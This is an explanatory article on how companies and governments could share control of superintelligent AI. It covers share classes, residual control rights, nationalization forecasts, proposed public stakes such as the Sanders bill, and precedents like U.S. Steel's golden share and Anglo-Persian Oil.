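# Joint control of superintelligence by companies and states

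## What joint control means and which decisions it divides

Under joint control of superintelligence, a private company and one or more governments share the main decisions about a superintelligent AI, or about the project that builds it, so that neither side can make all of those decisions alone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including AI research. Nobody has built it. Many proposals start with an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do, and then extend to superintelligence.

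The company in such an arrangement would be a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and people in the field often call them "the labs". A lab produces a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model while the developer still has it, which is one reason why guarding a model is a separate problem from owning it.

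At one extreme, a private company builds the AI under ordinary regulation. The state taxes the company, enforces liability and competition law, restricts some exports and otherwise treats the model as a product. At the other extreme, one state owns the project, employs the researchers, guards the weights and decides what the AI is for. Few technologies sit exactly at either extreme. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project* (2024), that private companies help develop the components even of nuclear weapons, though they may never possess an assembled weapon.

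A government shares control with a company if it can veto a release, even if it owns no part of the company. If it only holds a few shares without votes, the company still takes every decision alone, so control is not joint.

### Ownership and control

Owning a company means holding several rights at once, and lawyers can give those rights to different people.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 shares. A government fund holds 300 non-voting shares, the founders hold 360 voting shares, and outside investors hold the other 340, which also vote. If the company pays out a $1 billion profit, the fund receives $300 million, the founders $360 million and the investors $340 million. These amounts follow from cash-flow rights, which are each holder's claims on the company's money. Voting rights divide differently because only 700 shares vote. The founders hold 360 of those, about 51 percent, so they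 choose the board and, through it, the chief executive. The government fund receives 30 percent of the profit but has no shareholder vote.

The government might also sign a contract to rent the company's model for military logistics, in which the company promises to guard the weights to a military standard and give a month's notice of each release. If engineers find halfway through a training run that the next model can hack into banks, and neither the contract nor any statute covers this case, somebody still has to decide whether to continue the run. The residual control right is the right to decide whatever the contract and the law leave unsettled. Here the founders' board holds it, since a company's board ordinarily makes the decisions that haven't been assigned to anyone else. If the contract had given every unforeseen question to a government official, the state would hold the residual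 right, even if it sold all its shares.

In most businesses the unforeseen cases are few and minor, but with superintelligence they could include most of the important decisions. Aschenbrenner imagines a project deciding whether to delay its next training run by three months. Its safety measurements have turned ambiguous just as it receives intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A careful drafter could write a clause for that case now that Aschenbrenner has described it, but it is harder to provide for cases that nobody has described.

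Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, shows how far these rights can be separated. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one, Class A, for sale. Class A holders together have 49.9 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The remaining 50.1 percent belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five independent trustees, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither the Class F share nor the Class T share carries any claim on profits, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

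The founders also own ordinary shares. Based on figures in a companion Financial Express article, also headed *Anthropic IPO*, each keeps roughly 3.2 percent of Class A after the offering and 1.6 percent of the total vote. Together, the seven hold about 22 percent of Class A. If they vote together, their own shares and the Class F share give them about 61 percent of the general vote, but they still cannot appoint most of the board. The trust can appoint most of the board, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects.

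A government that bought every Class A share on the market would gain an enormous claim on Anthropic's profits but would still lose any contested general vote by 49.9 to 50.1. A takeover would not be quick after the founders left, either. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders and the Class F share are gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, a structure that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

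### The six decisions

A company and a state can also divide control over an AI. The state may tightly control how the company guards its model but have no influence on what the company trains next. Six decisions cover most of what they could divide.

| Decision | Private company under ordinary regulation | Project that one state owns and runs |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | The company's executives and board | The project's leadership, within its public budget |
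| How to secure it | The company, to the standard it will pay for | The state's security services |
| When to release it | The company, within product law | The government, which may never release it |
| Who may use it for what | The company, through its terms of use and within the law | The government |
| When to stop | The company, unless a court or regulator finds a breach of law | The government |
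| Who gets the money | Shareholders, after tax | The treasury |

The decisions depend on one another. Whoever chooses what to train also determines what can be released. Whoever physically guards the weights and the data centre could, in a crisis, prevent a release or switch the model off, regardless of the contract. The money is the easiest of the six to separate, as the 300 non-voting shares in the example showed.

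The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides the decisions in a similar way. It argues that the term "nationalization" can obscure the issue, and instead separates the questions of who has custody of a system, who may release it, who has access and who makes the final decision. Two American disputes of 2026 support this approach. In the first, the US Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic accepted lawful national-security work with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected. The dispute was over who could use the AI for what, and neither side's position depended on who owned the company.

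The second dispute concerned release. The government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review's reconstruction, nobody had clear authority to settle the matter, and White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and labs improvised a procedure. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division had first alerted the officials. In the terms used above, the authority to settle the dispute was a residual control right that no one had assigned. The case also shows that a table with two columns is a simplification, because the firm that owns the data centres may have its own say.

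### From one Project to control by steps

Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a shared project in 2024. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called his main claim descriptive, though he also argued at length that no other course was sane.

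His version is less of a state takeover than its reputation suggests. He thought the military might employ the researchers, but expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government. After the first dangerous years, the companies would pursue civilian uses privately, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Until then, the state would have final authority over nearly all of the six decisions. He left open how the chain of command and the checks on it would work, and complained that almost no one was studying the question.

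The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as a sign of growing demand for government involvement.

Cheng and Katzke, who research AI governance, answered Aschenbrenner later in 2024. They thought a single merged project was unlikely. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of workers, and some of the labs belonged to the world's largest corporations. A seizure would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and American policymakers would fear for the country's technical lead. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to add controls one at a time as its security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this gradual growth of state control over privately owned companies "soft nationalization",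 and said they were predicting it, not advocating it.

Aschenbrenner, like Cheng and Katzke, expected the companies to survive. The two forecasts differ on whether the labs would merge and whether control would come suddenly or gradually. Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better, because the labs remain separate rivals and the government's involvement has grown incident by incident. But Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, and he expected the state to appear inactive until shortly before it acted.

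By 2026 the argument had spread beyond specialists. An article in the Cairo Review describes a likely American path in which the state first learns what the labs are doing, then sets conditions on training and release, and then brings the labs into classified work and military supply. The state would seize the labs outright only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. The article treats China as a separate case, which it calls "state steering". Beijing can already direct private labs through party channels, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less reason to take them over.

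Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, because nationalization starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls and security vetoes. Much of this dispute is about what "nationalization" means. A definition that includes export controls will cover many companies that nobody would call nationalized. It is more informative to ask which of the six decisions a given measure shifts between companies and the state, and how far.

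### Reasons for sharing, and the position in December 2026

Advocates of joint control give four main reasons. On security, *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out a determined state without its own government's help. On cost, he expects the computing clusters and their power supply to need trillions in public money. On legitimacy, Kalash argues that citizens will more readily accept powerful AI companies if the public shares in the gains. On skill, The Cairo Review warns, with China in mind, that a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind, which is a reason to keep private companies involved.

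The leading American developers were still under private control in December 2026. Anthropic went public in mid-November, in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* describes as the largest initial offering in history. The offering added public shareholders but left the founders and the trust in charge.

Governments have begun to seek ownership stakes. In December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, of the companies in which the US government had taken stakes during Donald Trump's second term. The largest stake by far was about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump was reportedly considering one in Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. CBS News lists only some of the 41 holdings, and none of those listed is in a frontier developer. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants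 all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he flatly rejected nationalizing the frontier labs in the same interview. India has reportedly considered a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has received public support.

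The US government has gained influence over the models themselves mostly through voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 did not require licences but invited developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, and the White House and the leading companies reached an accord in September. Some company leaders now want the state to have stronger powers. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Also on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

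## The state as shareholder

A government can buy shares in a frontier developer or accept them as a gift. Ordinary shareholders elect the board and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on what to train or when to release it. Executives make most of the six decisions, so a government that owns shares can influence those decisions only indirectly, either through the board or informally, because a chief executive would rather not anger a large owner.

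### What a stake gives

Young technology companies often pay no dividends (profit paid out to shareholders), in which case a shareholder makes money only by selling shares. A shareholder may have enough votes to elect a director, or the company may promise it a board seat in a side agreement. Directors see plans and accounts that ordinary shareholders never see, but a government that only wants this information can negotiate for it in a contract.

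Non-voting shares bring the state money and little else, as with the government fund in the earlier example. A minority stake with votes has more influence when ownership is scattered, so 10 percent can matter a lot if nobody else holds more than 3 percent. A majority stake normally lets the state choose the board. Governments also take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the warrant is issued. If the state has a warrant for 50 shares at $20 and the price climbs to $100, it can pay $1,000 for shares worth $5,000. If the price falls to $10, it lets the warrant lapse. A warrant gives the state no votes until the state uses it to buy the shares.

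All of this assumes that each share carries one vote, which is often untrue in technology companies. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founders hold 150 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 850 ordinary shares with one vote each, so the founders have 1,500 of the 2,350 votes. If the state buys 50 ordinary shares, it owns 5 percent of the company but has 2.1 percent of the votes. If it buys 500, it owns half the company and collects half of every dividend, but has only 21.3 percent of the votes. The founders, with 15 percent of the shares, still have 63.8 percent of the votes, so they could outvote the state even if it owned all 850 ordinary shares.

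### The American offers of 2026

OpenAI raised the idea of public ownership in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper that proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. On its web page for the paper, OpenAI describes the proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper did not specify where the fund's first money would come from, and a passage quoted by Futurism calls for policymakers and AI companies to work that out together. Futurism objected that the plan would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when governments could expand programmes they have already tested.

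The fund in the April paper would have held a wide range of long-term assets in both AI developers and companies that use AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*. A fund like that owns small stakes in many companies and does not share control of any of them.

Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported on 6 June that White House officials were discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details. Trump told reporters that month that he would soon meet AI companies about federal stakes. He spoke of giving "pieces" to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to seed investment accounts for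 American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Both options concern who gets the money, and would not give the government a say in the other five decisions.

At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5 percent stake. The news outlet SAN valued the stake at nearly $43 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time. Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to put the same share into a common fund, modelled on the Alaska fund that pays residents a dividend from oil. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that Altman had suggested public equity before, but without giving up board positions.

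The talks were at a very early stage, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public-relations stunt or a political move to win favour with the administration. They had some reason to think so, since the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

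OpenAI has become more valuable since then. Playtech's *OpenAI atrage încă 11 miliarde de dolari* reports that investors put in $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make 5 percent worth about $62 billion. Trump's "I might" to TIME was not a commitment, and by early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a transfer.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June, two weeks before the 5 percent report, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had introduced a much larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the public half of each company. The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The definition includes developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, as well as data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics.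 A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, so Google could not keep both under one owner.

The proposal evidently takes account of founders whose shares carry ten votes each. Each company would have to issue new shares of each class to the fund in proportion to those already outstanding. In the example of 1,000 shares, the company would issue 150 new ten-vote shares and 850 new ordinary ones. The fund would then own 1,000 of 2,000 shares and have 2,350 of 4,700 votes, exactly half of each. The founders' share of the votes would drop from 63.8 to 31.9 percent. A state that instead bought 500 existing ordinary shares would also own half the company but have only about a fifth of the votes.

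Read literally, the bill's class-by-class rule would have Anthropic issue a second Class T share to the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the state would then each hold one of the two votes that choose most of the directors. If they disagreed, the vote would be tied, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

Later provisions of the bill would protect the state's half from dilution. Ordinarily, a shareholder with 5 percent of a company ends up with 2.5 percent if the company doubles its share count and the shareholder gets none of the new shares. Under the bill, a company would have to issue a matching share to the fund for every new share it issued, including shares for employees. A company that gave the fund fewer shares than it owed would have to issue enough extra shares to bring the public's holding to 60 percent.

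A commission of seven would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* describes an earlier outline that promised equal board representation, which the final text does not guarantee. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even against the company's financial interest, and nobody could sue them for it. Directors who ignore the owners' profits normally risk a lawsuit, so this protection matters as much as the votes do. It would let the fund's directors argue for stopping a profitable training run, although they would still need other directors to agree.

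Sanders told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no", and half the votes at shareholder meetings would provide roughly that. The fund could defeat any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone, so it would share control with the private owners in the sense used here.

The commission would be fairly well protected from the president, but less so from Congress. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than four could belong to one party. He would choose them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so the leaders of the two majorities would decide who could be considered.

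Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, the valuation given by Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), would together contribute about $0.9 trillion. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and data centre owners.

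Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Sanders says this money would come from dividends, because the fund would not sell its shares. But dividends go to all shareholders alike, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion on its half of the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money when he introduced the bill, and he acknowledged that many AI firms were not profitable. In his statement, he also says that if share values fell, the companies would bear the loss, not the government. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the yearly payments would still shrink if the fund lost value.

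Critics object to the size and uniformity of the holdings. TAG24's report notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10 percent of any listed company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that US law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, whereas the bill would put representatives of a single owner, with identical goals, on every competitor's board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same instructions. People who fear a race between developers might welcome some of that coordination, at least on safety.

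Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and no committee had held a hearing on it by July. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again, whatever the result of the November 2026 elections. A new version would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

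### Stakes that governments already hold

The usual precedent is the US government's holding in Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. That is about $20.50 a share. The government paid with money it had already promised to Intel, mostly grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support chip-making in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the deal as a fair exchange for money that taxpayers would otherwise have given away.

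The US government is Intel's largest shareholder but has almost no formal influence over the company. Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel also said when it announced the deal that the government would vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

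The warrant gives the government more influence over one decision it cares about, without any votes. If Intel gives up majority control of its chip-manufacturing business, the government may buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, according to Intel's announcement. By April 2026 the original stake was worth $36 billion, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports, or about $83 a share. The other owners would lose heavily if the government could buy at $20, so they have a reason to keep the factories. In U.S. Steel the government went further by taking a golden share, which gives it a direct veto over decisions such as plant closures.

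The paper profit on Intel, about $27 billion by April, has encouraged people who want more such deals. Axios notes that chip stocks in general were rising at the time, so this one purchase is weak evidence that governments pick companies well.

The US government would find it harder to take a stake in Nvidia than in Intel. The Business Times points out that the government could convert Intel's grants into shares, whereas Nvidia has received no equivalent funding. Trump said on 24 November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but he had not raised the idea with the company, and no one has given a size or structure. A stake in a chip supplier would also give the state at most indirect influence over what the developers train.

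In October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion directly in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own AI models, as part of a larger funding round. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, says this is probably the largest equity commitment the federal government has ever made to a technology company. A state corporation that manages government assets negotiated the terms. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on jobs and investment in Canada.

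The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". BetaKit mentions no board seat or ownership percentage, and the reporting duties it describes concern the economy more than the models. The staged payments could give Ottawa more leverage than the shares if the contract lets it withhold an instalment when it is unhappy. Cohere needs the money more than OpenAI does, so a government can probably get better terms from a smaller national champion than from a leading company.

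India's reported stake in Sarvam would rest on a different exchange, in which a state that pays for computing may ask for equity in return. The government has supplied domestic developers with public funding and computing power, and Kalash considers the principle significant. He describes the idea as something the government could pursue, so the stake is still a proposal.

Governments in the Gulf already own parts of leading American developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's funding rounds of March and November 2026, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). It was also one of four initial funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project. The Japanese group SoftBank has financial responsibility for Stargate, and OpenAI runs its operations. The reports do not give the size of MGX's holding in OpenAI, but SoftBank had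 invested $64.6 billion by October for about 13 percent. If the United States accepted its 5 percent, it would own part of a company in which a foreign government already had a financial interest.

### How partly state-owned firms perform

The best-known comparison of private, state-owned and mixed companies, *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989), is old and concerns heavy industry. It used 1983 figures for the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States and compared their profitability and efficiency, allowing for differences such as industry and size. Private firms did substantially better than both other groups. Mixed firms did no better than fully state-owned ones and appeared somewhat less profitable. This may be because managers who answer to two owners with opposite aims satisfy neither.

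Data from a single year cannot show whether state shareholders weaken firms or whether states tend to end up with shares in weak firms. Kole and Mulherin (1997), in *The Government as a Shareholder*, partly avoid this problem by studying 17 American companies in which the US government held between 35 and 100 percent of the shares. The government had seized these shares during the Second World War because they belonged to enemy owners, not because the companies were failing. The companies' performance did not differ significantly from that of private firms in the same industries.

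Findings on mixed firms also depend on what the firms are compared with. Gupta (2005), in *Partial Privatization and Firm Performance*, studied Indian state companies that sold minority stakes on the stock market while the government kept control. Profitability, productivity and investment all rose. This suggests that state companies can benefit from admitting private investors, but a frontier developer that sold shares to the state would be moving in the opposite direction.

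*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examines a case closer to the current proposals, in which state funds buy shares in listed companies. Share prices rose when a fund announced its purchase, but by less than when a comparable private investor bought. The gap was wider when the fund took board seats, and when a fund under tight government control bought a larger stake. The paper interprets the gap as the cost of political influence.

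I would not use any of these studies to make forecasts about superintelligence, and neither side of the debate should. They suggest that a passive owner does less harm to a company than an active one, which is a problem for joint control because a passive owner controls nothing. All four studies also measure performance mainly by profits, productivity or share prices, so if a state's directors persuaded a developer to delay a dangerous model for six months, the delay would count as poor performance.

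### A stake or a tax

Kalash makes the fullest case for a small public stake. He argues that it would make the companies more acceptable to the public and give the state something in return for public computing power, defence contracts and help with energy. A company facing strict regulation or a forced break-up may find the goodwill worth a few percent of its equity.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, replied, "JUST. TAX. THEM." The companies could pay a percentage of their pre-tax income, or the government could tax tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure use of their models. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI firms to support displaced workers. Anthropic's Amodei has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could finance a basic income.

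Owning shares in a company and taxing its profit can raise similar amounts for the government. If a company earns $1 billion and pays all of it out, a 5 percent shareholder gets $50 million, and so does a government that levies an extra 5 percent tax on the profit. The results differ when the company makes losses or reinvests everything. A government collects no profit tax from a firm with no profit, while a shareholder has an asset that may still be rising in value and that it can sell. This is the best financial argument for a stake in companies that may lose money for years and then become enormously valuable. The argument is much weaker for the Sanders bill, which relies on dividends and keeps the shares.

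The main objection to a stake is that it gives the state a conflict of interest. Axios observes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and Kalash fears that a part-owner will investigate less aggressively. The objection is weakened by the 21 percent federal tax on company profits, which already gives the treasury more from a profitable OpenAI than a 5 percent stake would. But the tax applies to every company, so it gives the government little reason to care which developer wins, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give it one. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the favouritism among them, although the state would still do better if no newcomer displaced them.

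Kalash would restrict the state's stake. A fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold the shares. Its votes would be capped or suspended, any directors would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate, and the company would get no bailout and no exemption from competition or liability law. Under these restrictions, the stake would raise money and perhaps trust without changing who controls the company. Sanders rejects this arrangement and wants the votes as well as the money. He told the Associated Press that people like Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with 5 percent.

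A later government can also undo a tax more easily than a stake. Congress can change a tax rate in the next budget, but a shareholding lasts until someone sells it, and SAN notes that Washington's recent deals set no terms for a sale. When the government took shares in General Motors and Chrysler during the financial crisis of the late 2000s, it said from the start that it would sell once the companies had recovered. There is no such plan for its stakes in Intel and in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner in which the Pentagon is now the largest shareholder.

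## Special shares, appointed directors and vetoes

Under the Sanders bill, the public would have to own half of a company before it could block a decision. A golden share gives its holder a veto over a list of decisions, whatever the share's economic size, so it can require almost no capital. It may carry no dividend and no other votes. Anthropic's Class T share uses a similar technique for a private trust.

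Golden shares became common in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's governments sold state companies but wanted to keep some control over the strategic ones. Britain has one in the arms maker BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) note in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government ownership of AI companies, uses the term more loosely, for any partial equity stake. In the stricter sense used here, the 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed with Washington would be a golden share only if it came with a veto.

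A state can also ask for the right to appoint a director, but the rest of the board can outvote that director unless the company's charter says otherwise. The charter is the founding document that sets out what the company may do and what rights each class of share has. A limit in the charter is harder to evade than one in an ordinary contract, because an act that breaks the charter can be legally void, while a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay compensation.

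### From the board's proposal to the state's answer

The U.S. Steel share combines all three devices, and a plant closure there would show how they work together. If the managers wanted to close a mill, they would take the proposal to the board, where the government's director could argue and vote against it. That director would probably be outvoted if the others were united, because the Japanese owner, Nippon Steel, appoints up to eight directors.

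The company's lawyers then check whether the closure is on the list of matters that need consent. If it is, the company must get written consent from the holder of the golden share or the holder's representative. Without that consent, the mill stays open, even though the board has voted to close it. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power* quotes a charter clause that makes any action without the required consent "null and void".

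As the holder, the state could also stop the closure by not replying, without giving a decision or a reason. If a charter requires written consent, silence has the same effect as refusal, and The Deep Dive's account mentions no deadline for a reply.

### The U.S. Steel share

President Joe Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. In June, Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon paid nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel. The government paid nothing for its golden share, which it received in exchange for approving the deal. David Plotinsky, a former acting head of the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to receive shares in companies it reviews.

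According to Friedman and colleagues, the government can block:

- cuts to the investment promised in the agreement, about $11 billion by 2028
- a change of the company's name or headquarters
- a move of its legal home out of the United States
- the transfer of production or jobs abroad
- material purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

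The government also appoints one director. A separate committee of three independent directors checks compliance with the agreement and reports to the board and the government. The share pays no dividend, and the government cannot transfer it.

Trump holds the U.S. Steel share personally. His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) identifies the holder as "I, President Donald J. Trump". He named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the share's powers, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department, as the government's director. When Trump leaves office, the charter passes the veto to the Treasury and Commerce departments rather than to the next president, according to the CNBC report carried in Metals Mine's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel*. The letter cites a later version of the charter than the one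 The Deep Dive describes, so some details may have changed.

The one well-documented use of the golden share was a threat to invoke it. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers. It soon reversed the decision. The White House then said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

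U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, has since denied that Trump vetoed anything at Granite City. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he says nothing in the share stops the company from doing what it wants, but concedes that it would need approval to close a plant. When a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, he answered "A little bit" and described informal conversations in which officials press the company to grow instead of cutting (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

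These accounts are compatible if the government threatened a veto and the company backed down before the government cast one. The number of formal vetoes would then be zero, even though the share had kept slabs moving to Granite City.

The share has also affected people who have no rights under it. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reports labour experts' view that the steelworkers' union could gain leverage, because the veto already protects against some job losses that the union would otherwise have to bargain over. The experts also expected talks to move more slowly, since the company can no longer freely change its investment plans. One called the share a "wild card" under a president who is not committed to unions. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argues that the share put Trump in a difficult position,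 because voters can reasonably blame him for a closure that he could veto but allows.

### Anglo-Persian Oil in 1914

The British navy was switching from coal to oil before the First World War and wanted a secure supply. In May 1914 the government agreed to put £2.2 million into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP. The Spectator (1914) reported that month that the investment would consist of £2 million in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures, a form of loan. The government would have a majority of the share capital, which later histories put at 51 or 53 percent.

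The government would also appoint two directors with a veto over every board decision. Encyclopaedia Iranica adds that the veto covered the company's subsidiaries. The government needed the veto even as majority owner, because two directors could not win a vote on a larger board, and replacing the whole board over a single disagreement would have left ministers running an oil company. The veto let ministers stop one decision and leave the rest of the business to the oilmen.

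In practice, the Treasury narrowed the veto with the Bradbury letter, which assured the company that the government would use the power only on a few subjects, chiefly foreign, naval and military policy and any sale of the company, and would stay out of ordinary commercial business. Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* describes the veto as covering questions of British national interest, which is closer to the letter than to the formal terms. By most accounts, the government never formally used the veto.

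The American and British arrangements deal with unforeseen cases in opposite ways. The U.S. Steel charter lists what the government can block and leaves everything else to the company. The 1914 agreement let the British government block anything, and the letter listed the subjects on which it expected to do so. The British government thus kept a negative version of the residual control right described in the first section, because its directors could block decisions even on problems nobody had foreseen. The company had to trust the government to keep its word, since a letter of assurance is weaker than a clause in the charter.

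### China's special management shares

Since 2015, the Chinese state has used small stakes with unusual rights in private media and internet companies. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state investors to demand a stake of at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by NZ Herald. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* says that in 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all online news providers to adopt the system.

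The best-documented case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 three state groups paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary and the right to nominate one of three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official from the regulator. The subsidiary's charter gives him a say over strategy, investment, mergers, profits, and the appointment and pay of its top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

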